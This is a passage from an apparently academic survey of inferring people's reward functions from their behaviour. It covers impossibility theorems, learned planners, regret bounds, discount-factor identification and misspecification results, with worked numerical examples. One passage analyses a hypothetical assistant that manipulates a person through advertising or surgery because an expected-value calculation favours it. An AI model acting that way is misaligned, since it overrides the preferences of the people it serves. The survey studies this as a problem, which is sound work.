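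Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, the person's behaviour is what is, and the person's reward function is what ought to be. To infer the reward function from behaviour, the observer has to assume something about the planner, that is, about how the reward function influences behaviour. They call an assumption *normative* if it allows the observer to choose between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. No observation can support such an assumption, because both pairs predict the same observations.

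*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies Hume's argument that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" to every method that learns values from data about people. Someone may choose one option over another out of deep moral conviction, on a whim, to follow the crowd, because they misunderstand the options, or to influence what the machine does later. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that assuming a framework, such as that people have a utility function, and using the data only to estimate its parameters does not close the gap between "is" and "ought", because the framework is itself a normative commitment.

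That answer is correct but incomplete, because it treats all such commitments alike. Assuming that people rarely want the opposite of what they pursue is also a commitment, but the calculation for Ben shows how much an observer gains from it at almost no risk.

The comparison with Hume also confuses the question of what Ben wants with the question of what a friend ought to do for him. Only the second is about what ought to be. Whether Ben likes the café better than doughnuts seems to be an ordinary fact about him, like the cards in Bob's hand, and the theorems show only that it can't be deduced from his actions. A friend might still find it out another way, perhaps by asking him. It is less clear that there is a fact about whether his daily doughnut is a mistake. If Ben enjoys it every time and regrets it every evening, two people could know everything about his mind and still disagree about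 whether his friend should respect the enjoyment or the regret.

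## Adding information that behaviour does not contain

If two explanations of an agent predict the same actions, an observer needs information from another source to choose between them. For example, a friend of Ben's might hear him complain about his daily doughnut, know what he wants on some other occasion, or assume that people seldom act against their own wishes. Each of these helps, but each relies on its own assumption and fails to rule out some false explanations.

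### Tasks where the observer knows the reward

The student who rested on Monday was either overconfident about finishing the section or placed a high value on a free Monday. Suppose it is Tuesday, the section is unfinished, and a friend offers a choice between 7 for certain and 10 if the section is done by the evening. An overconfident student who puts the chance of finishing at 90% expects 9 from the second offer and takes it, while a realistic student who puts the chance at 50% expects 5 and takes the 7. The value of a free Monday doesn't affect this choice, so the choice reveals whether the student is overconfident.

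The friend has to assume that the student cares only about getting the larger expected payment. A student with realistic expectations who took the bet to motivate themselves to work harder would look overconfident.

Sport offers some cases where the reward can reasonably be assumed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The server is assumed to get 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

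A task with a known reward also lets the observer test for the absurd planners that behaviour alone can never exclude. Someone with a reversed planner would pick the worse payment, and someone following a fixed script would make the same choice whatever the payments. But the observer learns only how the person plans in that task, and has to assume that they plan the same way elsewhere. Most of Banavar and Bansak's participants seemed to change strategy even between judging immigrants and judging Senate candidates.

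### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's whole planner without a list of candidate biases. They represented the planner as a neural network structured like value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly. Training can alter the details of the network's calculation. If the reward functions are known, the program adjusts the network until its output matches the demonstrator's policies. If the network is fixed, the program can adjust the reward function in the same way.

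The first of their two algorithms assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed while it infers the rewards in the other tasks. The second algorithm is given no rewards, but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, uses it to infer provisional rewards for the demonstrator, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

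Shah and colleagues ran the tests in random 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. They simulated 12 demonstrators: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, an overconfident and an underconfident one, and a noisy version of each. The observer saw 8,000 policies from a demonstrator. The first algorithm received the reward functions for 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000. The second received no reward functions for these policies, but it also used 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers computed the best policy for it and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward that policy collected.

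| How the observer models the planner | Reward, all 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Reward, noisy naive discounter | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% | 62.0% |
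| Network and rewards learned together, from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% | 63.6% |
| The same without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 25.7% |

(The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second algorithm with the optimal demonstrator. Its results table has that figure under a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn, and 88.5% under the joint version that the text describes. The difference is too small to matter here.)

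On average, the two methods that learn the planner did better than the two that assume one. Known rewards helped most with the noisy naive discounter, whose systematic departures from optimality are the largest. For that demonstrator, the second algorithm did slightly worse than assuming Boltzmann rationality, which is unsurprising because the algorithm's assumption fit the demonstrator poorly.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from using an inexact network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. Their evidence is that the exact planner recovered 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator, about 10 points more than the learned networks. But the exact planner was the right model for that demonstrator, and it recovered only 8.7% with the noisy optimal demonstrator. Learning the planner gained between 7 and 22 points on average over assuming one, so on these figures the benefit and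 the loss are similar in size.

The row without the optimal start illustrates the impossibility theorem. This version predicted the demonstrator's actions in new mazes better than any other but recovered almost none of the reward, so choosing among the six models by predictive accuracy would have selected the one that inferred the objective worst. Its score was the same 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the network had learned to produce the behaviour without using the inferred rewards and that those rewards contained no information about what the demonstrators wanted. The exact planner recovered more of the reward but predicted actions less well, partly because several actions are often equally good and a correct reward function doesn't determine which of them the demonstrator will take.

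Better networks than those of 2019 would reduce the loss from inexact planning, but the observer would still need thousands of tasks in which it already knows what a person wants.

### Declared limits on how much people lose

The second algorithm never specifies how close to optimal the demonstrator has to be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express this as a number. They consider several demonstrators who pursue the same objective with different skill. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer specifies a bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how much reward per step that demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, then keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their bounds.

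Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s)$ be the chance of starting in state $s$. A reward function $R$ remains possible if there are values $V$ such that

$$V(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)R(s,a)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k.$$

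The first line makes $V$ at least as high as any policy can achieve, and the second keeps each demonstrator's value within $\varepsilon_k$ of $V$. All the constraints are linear in $R$ and $V$, so linear programming can solve them. They include no model of how the demonstrators choose. Rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1, which gives the bounds a fixed scale.

For example, two taxi drivers want to take passengers to the airport by the route their firm likes best. The motorway is in fact worth 1 and the other routes 0. The first driver takes the motorway on half of all trips and the coast road on the rest. The second alternates between the motorway and the town centre. Each driver loses 0.5 per trip on average, and the observer has declared 0.5 as the bound on each driver's average loss.

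| Reward for motorway, coast, town | First driver loses | Second driver loses | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0, ⅔, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Neither driver chooses routes well, but their records together rule out the hypothesis that only the coast road matters, which the first driver's record alone would have allowed. The fourth row, in which the motorway is worthless, is still possible. A third driver with a bound of 0.2, who takes the motorway on eight trips in ten and each of the other two routes on one, would rule it out.

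Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require the declared bounds to hold. The first applies when some average of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to ideal. Under any reward function that remains, the truly best policy then loses at most the distance between that average and the ideal, plus the corresponding average of the bounds. The second guarantee can hold even if every demonstrator is poor. For every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's behaviour must be evidence against it, and that demonstrator's bound must be nearly exact, which means the observer must know quite precisely how poor the demonstrator is.

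The reward function in the bottom row of the table makes every route worth the same, so nobody ever loses anything and no bound can rule it out. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the reward functions that remain, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline such as random behaviour. In the example, this rule gives all the reward to the motorway, because the drivers take it more often than a random driver would. It gets the right answer by treating frequency as a sign of value, and would fail if both drivers had the same bad habit.

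In their main experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one. The researchers set a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the truly best policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the average behaviour of demonstrators who each missed 19 shortcuts. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, regret fell to 0.002 with the researchers' method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

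They also tested the idea on a small language model, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made errors with the rest. The learned model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

When an observer outside a simulation doesn't know the bounds, Kim and colleagues advise starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually, while checking performance on held-out data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. But if the observer sets a bound of 0.3 for the two taxi drivers, it rules out the true reward function, and the observer gets no warning because equal rewards still satisfy every constraint. To check performance, the observer also needs a measure of success that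 doesn't come from the demonstrations, such as a driving examiner's marks or the payments in the bingo-cage experiment, from which one can calculate what each student's errors cost. In both cases, the bound comes from a task with a known reward, and the observer has to assume that people do about as well in other tasks.

Any bound on regret is also biased, because it can rule out explanations in which people err badly, including most reversed planners, but can never rule out the explanation that the person meant to do exactly what they did. For example, it can count against the overconfident student, who lost a point by resting, but never against the realistic one.

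### Payoffs that change only the future

To tell impatience from taste, economists look for something that changes an action's later consequences but not its immediate ones. If the agent's behaviour responds, the agent must care about the future, and the size of the response indicates how much.

Suppose a café's loyalty card expires tomorrow, and a full card earns a free slice of cake. A customer with nine stamps can fill the card by buying a coffee today, but a customer with eight cannot. The coffee tastes the same to both. Customers with eight stamps buy a coffee 50% of the time, and customers with nine buy one 80% of the time. Of those who come back with a full card, 86% collect the cake.

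With Gumbel shocks and a value of 0 for walking past, a full card tomorrow is worth $-\log 0.14=1.97$. The extra stamp raises the log-odds of buying today by $\log 4-\log 1=1.39$. This difference is due only to tomorrow's cake, so $\gamma\times1.97=1.39$, and $\gamma$ is about 0.7.

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, worked out what such *exclusion restrictions* reveal in general. One of their examples is a petrol station's reward scheme, studied by Rossi, in which drivers bought petrol more often as they came closer to a reward. In another, from American drug insurance, patients paid 25% of the cost of their prescriptions over one range of yearly spending, and all of it once the total reached $2,510. A patient who looks ahead and is close to that threshold late in the year cuts back before reaching it, while one who ignores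 the future cuts back only afterwards.

Abbring and Daljord show that a restriction of this kind usually narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values, although researchers had often assumed that it fixes a single one. In one of their numerical examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well, because an agent can respond just as strongly to large future stakes that it discounts heavily as to small ones that it discounts lightly. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop for good, only one value fits. Some records are not consistent with any discount factor, so data can refute the restriction, whereas they cannot refute an assumption about reversed planners. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) restricts the shape of the payoff function instead.

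In the café example, the restriction assumes that the coffee that earns the ninth stamp gives the customer nothing extra today, which is false for a customer who enjoys completing cards. A perfectly patient customer who thinks there is only a 70% chance that the café will honour the card also behaves exactly like one who trusts the café and has $\gamma=0.7$. Economists exclude the distrustful customer by assuming that people's beliefs match the true odds.

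Separating ordinary impatience from an extra preference for immediate rewards is harder still. A common model gives a future reward $t$ steps away a weight of $b\delta^t$, where $b$ below 1 represents that extra preference. A person with $b=0.7$ and $\delta=0.9$ and one with $b=0.9$ and $\delta=0.7$ both give tomorrow a weight of 0.63, although the first would benefit much more from help sticking to a plan. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that two exclusion restrictions and at least three periods of choices usually narrow the possible pairs of $b$ and $\delta$ to a finite number. In the paper's simulations, however, the data gave good estimates of the product $b\delta$ but poor estimates of $b$ and $\delta$ separately. The proofs also require a sophisticated agent, meaning one that correctly anticipates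 its own future preference for immediate rewards.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals like the gym-goer's, which define present bias. Someone who foresees such reversals may give something up to prevent them, for instance by locking savings away with no immediate benefit. They think this kind of choice may be a more promising source of evidence, though they know of no one who has built it formally into a method for models like theirs.

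### What people say

If Ben's planner can be any function, asking him whether he likes doughnuts gives an observer no information about whether he does. Speaking is an action, so for any objective Ben might have, some planner would make him say "I'd rather eat at the café". Reports help because people are mostly truthful about what they want, and an observer who uses them needs a model of when they aren't.

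Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in at the last moment. An observer with models of her speech and her behaviour would normally multiply the two likelihoods, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the result can be worthless when either model is wrong.

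Suppose the observer thinks that she names the food she prefers 99% of the time and eats it 90% of the time. She says "toast" once and eats cake four times. Her statement gives odds of 99 to 1 for toast, and her meals give odds of $9^4$, or 6,561, to 1 for cake. Combining the two gives odds of about 66 to 1 for cake. The observer becomes confident even though the two sources contradict each other, and the conclusion mostly reflects which model the observer happened to make more extreme.

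The remedy from the earlier sections is to add candidates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she names a food at random, and a 10% chance that she eats cake nine times in ten out of habit. Her words now favour toast by 16 to 1 and her meals favour cake by 10 to 1, so the probability that she prefers toast is 61%. Further slices of cake barely change this, because habit explains them as well as desire does. The 61% depends heavily on the two guesses of 10%, but it is at least a reason for a helper to find out more before throwing away the cake.

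Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead start from the two reward functions that the sources suggest and ask what a good compromise must include. One of their requirements is that it keep every trade-off between the two. Suppose the woman says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones, and the choices are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is. An assistant that considered only the cheapest and fastest flights would overlook both.

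A competing requirement is that where both sources recommend the same behaviour, most of the remaining reward functions should recommend it too. Otherwise, the assistant would have to ask about everything. But the sources may agree on a mistake, perhaps because the person deceives herself in both what she says and what she does. The more an observer trusts agreement, the less protection it has against such shared mistakes. The paper's own method looks for reward functions whose best behaviour lies between what the two sources recommend, and it struck a reasonable balance in a simple simulated environment.

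Asking the student "How likely are you to finish in a day?" could settle whether they are overconfident or realistic, provided they plan with the probability they report. Someone who says 50% but plans as if it were 90% would mislead the observer, and the planning fallacy may well work like that for some people.

### Looking inside the agent

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player named Alice calls Bob's bet either to win money or to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it could differ, and they write down two short programs she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates the same chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program would conclude that Alice wants the money if she is running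 the first, and wants to flatter Bob if she is running the second.

Inspection provides a new kind of evidence because it distinguishes explanations that predict the same action. If nothing in Alice's head works out the odds, the explanation that she acts on the odds is false, however well it predicts her play. Inspection could also rule out the indifferent planner, since a system that compares the expected results of several actions isn't just following a list.

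But the conclusion about Alice depends on the labels. If the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program is really the chance that Bob has the better hand, the program calls when Bob is probably beaten, as a player who wants money would. Her objective is then the opposite, although the code is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the old philosophical problem of how symbols get their meaning. Brains don't come with labels, and the same difficulty arises for the internal evidence that researchers collect from language models.

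The observer can investigate what a number in Alice's head means by watching when it changes. If it rises in hands that she goes on to win, it is presumably her estimate of the chance of winning, and if it falls in those hands, it is presumably her estimate of the chance of losing. This assumes that her estimates are usually right. An Alice who reads people badly and hopes to lose could have the same number as one who reads them well and hopes to win, so the observer needs an assumption about how rational she is to work out what she believes.

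Armstrong and Mindermann concede that if Alice were human, we could probably tell whether she was playing for money by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a hand she knows will win, she isn't playing for money. But they argue that we can infer this from one hand only because we already assume a great deal about people.

### Judgements about what counts as a mistake

The assumptions people already make about each other may be useful data. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since the impossibility theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that writing down a small set of these would let a machine infer the rest from data.

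Observers may agree partly because they know their own wishes and lapses and assume that other people are similar. No amount of watching Ben could justify that assumption, but it is a good one for humans observing other humans, whereas a machine has no such example to start from.

In the chocolate auction, assumptions and experiments can each rule out some of the six explanations that fitted the bids. If we assume that hearing a random number doesn't make naming a similar price more enjoyable, three remain. An auction without the words "sweet" and "sour" would then show whether the bidder prefers milk. If the bidder prefers dark, we still need to know whether the words changed the bidder's pleasure or only the price they named. Most people would probably say only the price, though they would be less sure than they were about the random number.

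Shared judgements are least reliable in cases like this last one. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence of how much such judgements vary. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also alter what people say about their own values. For Ben's doughnut, an observer would have to decide whose judgement to use and when to ask for it.

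The decision matters more when the observer can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that could change what someone does through manipulative advertising or, at the extreme, brain surgery. Afterwards the person eagerly pursues something new. They may be rationally following a new desire, or they may still have their old desires but be unable to act on them because of what the assistant did. Both interpretations fit everything the person does before and after.

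An assistant that considers the first reading unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, may still manipulate the person. Suppose it is 95% sure that only the old desires count. If it leaves the person alone, they get 10 by either standard. If it manipulates them, they get 9.8 by the old desires and 20 by a new one that is very easy to satisfy. The expected value of manipulating is $0.95\times9.8+0.05\times20=10.31$, which is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates them. If the person makes mistakes, the assistant has another reason to take over, since it could pursue their old desires better than they do.

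To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an assistant overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. This definition covers the advertiser and the surgeon, but also an assistant that leaves people to make their own mistakes. They admit that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination.

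## Testing for a decision procedure that was left out

All the methods so far require the observer's list to include the agent's true planner or something close to it. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, but the observer usually still gets an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the model then still implies a well-defined reward function, but it may differ from the agent's own.

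A good fit to an agent's behaviour does not show that the observer has assumed the right decision procedure. Skalse points out that a Boltzmann-rational planner with the right reward function can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. An observer who assumes this planner and allows any reward function can therefore fit such a policy perfectly, however the agent really decides.

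### Good predictions and a wrong objective

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The observer knows the utility of working and wants to infer $R$.

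A perfect optimiser would work on the first day or never. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth. Suppose the observer assumes that she is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown strength. With each day of waiting, the observer becomes surer that she doesn't care about the task, and after six days is very confident that $R$ is below 1. Throughout the wait, the observer correctly predicts that she will wait again. When she works, the observer can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour, and the estimate of $R$ returns to roughly where it started.

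Steinhardt and Evans also tried an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting. This observer never became confident that Alice didn't care, because a hyperbolic discounter can put off a task she cares about. Suppose that $R$ is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and that Alice is a naive discounter with $k=1$. Working today is worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ to her, while working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3=0.33$, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when 0.25 is better than nothing and she finally does the task, although its reward is two and a half times as large as the effort it takes.

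Predictive accuracy can even favour the wrong objective. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but a small error about how the person plans may bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable, but not certain, that more detailed predictions would favour the correct goal, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy studying. As a reason for doubt, they point out that language models which treated text as a simple chain of words had predicted it better than models built on grammar, contrary to what linguistic theory suggested.

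An observer can also be wrong about what the agent knows, remembers or is able to do. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer who considers only planners that never forget anything may conclude that the person likes resetting them.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions still lead to the right reward function. Let $p$ be the planner that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the agent has. An agent with reward function $R$ follows the policy $g(R)$, and with unlimited data the observer settles on some $R'$ for which $p(R')$ is the same policy. The planner $p$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if

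$$p(R')=g(R)\;\Rightarrow\;R'\equiv R\qquad\text{for all } R \text{ and } R',$$

where $\equiv$ means "close enough". The definition also requires that $p$ and $g$ differ, that $p$ could produce every policy that $g$ does, and that $p$ would give a good enough answer if it were the true planner. Skalse and Abate use two standards of "close enough". The weaker one requires $R$ and $R'$ to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

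An observer who assumes the agent is a perfect optimiser takes whatever it does to be optimal. If the agent ever acts suboptimally, the observer infers a reward function with the wrong optimal policies, so the inference fails by either standard.

The assumption of a Boltzmann-rational planner meets the weaker standard much more easily. It is enough that the agent's real planner gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. For example, suppose the student with the unfinished paper picks the better action 80% of the time, whatever is at stake. The $Q$ values of writing and resting differ by 1 on Monday and, if the section is unfinished, by 4 on Tuesday. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$ infers a difference of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ on both days. The observer can still tell which action is better each day, but not which mistake is worse.

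| Policy | True regret | Regret by the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rest on Monday, then write | 1 | 1.39 |
| Write on Monday, then rest whatever happens | 2 | 0.69 |

The observer therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so the inference fails the stronger standard. To meet that standard, the observer can be wrong only about the noise level $\beta$ for the Boltzmann-rational planner, and only about the weight on entropy for the soft planner. A wrong noise level multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse argues that other planners will probably behave in much the same way.

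None of these planners tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard.

### A small error in the discount factor

Suppose Carla can buy a coat now and pay for it next month. The coat is worth 37 to her, and the payment feels like a loss of 40 when she makes it. Her monthly discount factor is 0.9, so buying is worth $37-0.9\times40=1$, and with $\beta=1$ she accepts 73% of such offers. An observer who knows the size of this loss but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can explain the same behaviour only if the coat is worth 39 to her, because $39-0.95\times40$ is also 1.

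| Reward function | Worth of the coat | Buying, at a discount factor of 0.9 | Buying, at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's own | 37 | 1 | −1 |
| Inferred | 39 | 3 | 1 |

The inferred worth is only about 5% too high. But a friend who thinks 0.95 is a sensible degree of patience, and wants to help Carla live by it, would use the inferred reward to recommend buying the coat, when under her own reward function she should not buy it.

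A closer guess at the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. If the observer had assumed 0.91, the same reversal would happen with a purchase worth 181 and a payment of 200, though the stakes would have to be five times as high. A reversal happens only if the payment multiplied by the error in the discount factor is more than what Carla thinks she gains by buying. An observer who can put an upper limit on her rewards therefore has some protection. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results can fail when the observer knows enough about the reward function. For instance, a wrong discount factor does no harm if the agent cares about only one transition.

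Wrong assumptions about transition probabilities cause similar errors. An observer who thought the overconfident student knew the true odds would have inferred that a free Monday was worth 4 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the example of an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so the agent acts the same way under either. On a floor that isn't slippery, a step to the right always goes straight, so the first function gives 1 and the second gives −1.

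### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The 2023 results require the inferred reward function to have exactly the right best policies or ranking of policies, so they don't show whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the reward. To answer this, Skalse and Abate needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Comparing the functions' numbers directly doesn't work, because potential shaping can change every number without changing the ranking, and two functions with tiny numbers can be close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

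They use a *STARC metric*, which first removes the differences that don't matter. Take all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, and let $c(R)$ be the smallest of them, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $c(R)$ by its own size gives a standard version $s(R)$. The distance is then

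$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert.$$

The distance $d$ between two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated, meaning their standard versions are at right angles. The distance also limits regret. If a change of policy looks like an improvement under $R_2$, the loss it causes under $R_1$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times $d$. In the worst case, the loss is also at least some other constant times $d$, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary to keep the worst-case loss small.

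With this measure, the results for the discount factor and the transition probabilities are just as bad as before. However small the error, none of the three standard planners guarantees a distance below 0.5. For Carla, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0 at a discount factor of 0.9 but 1 at 0.95.

Skalse and Abate then consider an agent whose policy is always very close to what the assumed planner would produce. They prove that this small difference is harmless exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No planner that responds continuously to rewards has this property, so neither noisy planner does. For example, a cat chooses the sunny room 50.25% of the time if its $Q$ for that room is 0.01 above its $Q$ for the kitchen, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 below. The two policies differ by only half a percentage point,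 but the distance between the reward functions is 1.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because an observer who confuses these two cats loses almost nothing relative to the noise in the cat's choices. Skalse concedes that the proof depends on agents who are nearly indifferent. Evidence from a source other than behaviour can help by showing that the agent cares about the choice. Requiring a reward function to contain large numbers doesn't help, because potential shaping can make them large without strengthening the agent's preferences.

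### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a negative result. They describe the reward function by parameters $\theta$ and measure the error in the assumed planner by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts draws from another. For any environment with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed planner, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the planner's. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, but the squared error in the inferred $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible.

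Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. Under a few unusual values of $\theta$, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval can be so narrow that the overall distribution hardly changes, but someone who knew about this quirk would draw a completely different conclusion from the record. They say that a real person is unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the recorded points.

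Their positive result rules out such quirks by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed policy and $\pi^*$ the real one, then

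$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Halving the error in the planner therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. For an agent who discounts by $\gamma^*$ when the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence on the right is at most

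$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. For Carla this limit is 1,600, while the actual divergence is 0.46, so the formula gives a guarantee in principle but little practical guidance.

Carla's case also explains why two groups of researchers proved such different results. Hong and colleagues measure error in the parameters, which is small here because 39 is close to 37, whereas Skalse and Abate measure error in the ranking of policies, and that ranking is reversed for a more patient person. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, which is why they didn't try to bound performance. Skalse and Abate also object that the positive result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that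 nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

In their experiments, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal from the behaviour of a simulated agent. The observer assumed the agent was noisily optimal, but the agent actually underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too steeply. The error in the inferred value rose steadily with the divergence between the agent's policy and the assumed one. The same happened in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

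They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a model that mixed near-optimal play with this human policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the human share grew. But increasing that share moved the observer's model directly towards the correct one, whereas psychologists refining a model of human behaviour don't know which changes will bring it closer to the truth. The unknown objective was also a single number in every experiment, so there was little opportunity for the reversals that Skalse and Abate describe.

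*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical guarantee. If some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, acting on the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. This condition still holds when the observer assumes the wrong noise level, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range the observer allows. It fails for Carla when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, because no single value of the coat then explains her behaviour under every payment schedule.

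### Biases that make behaviour more informative

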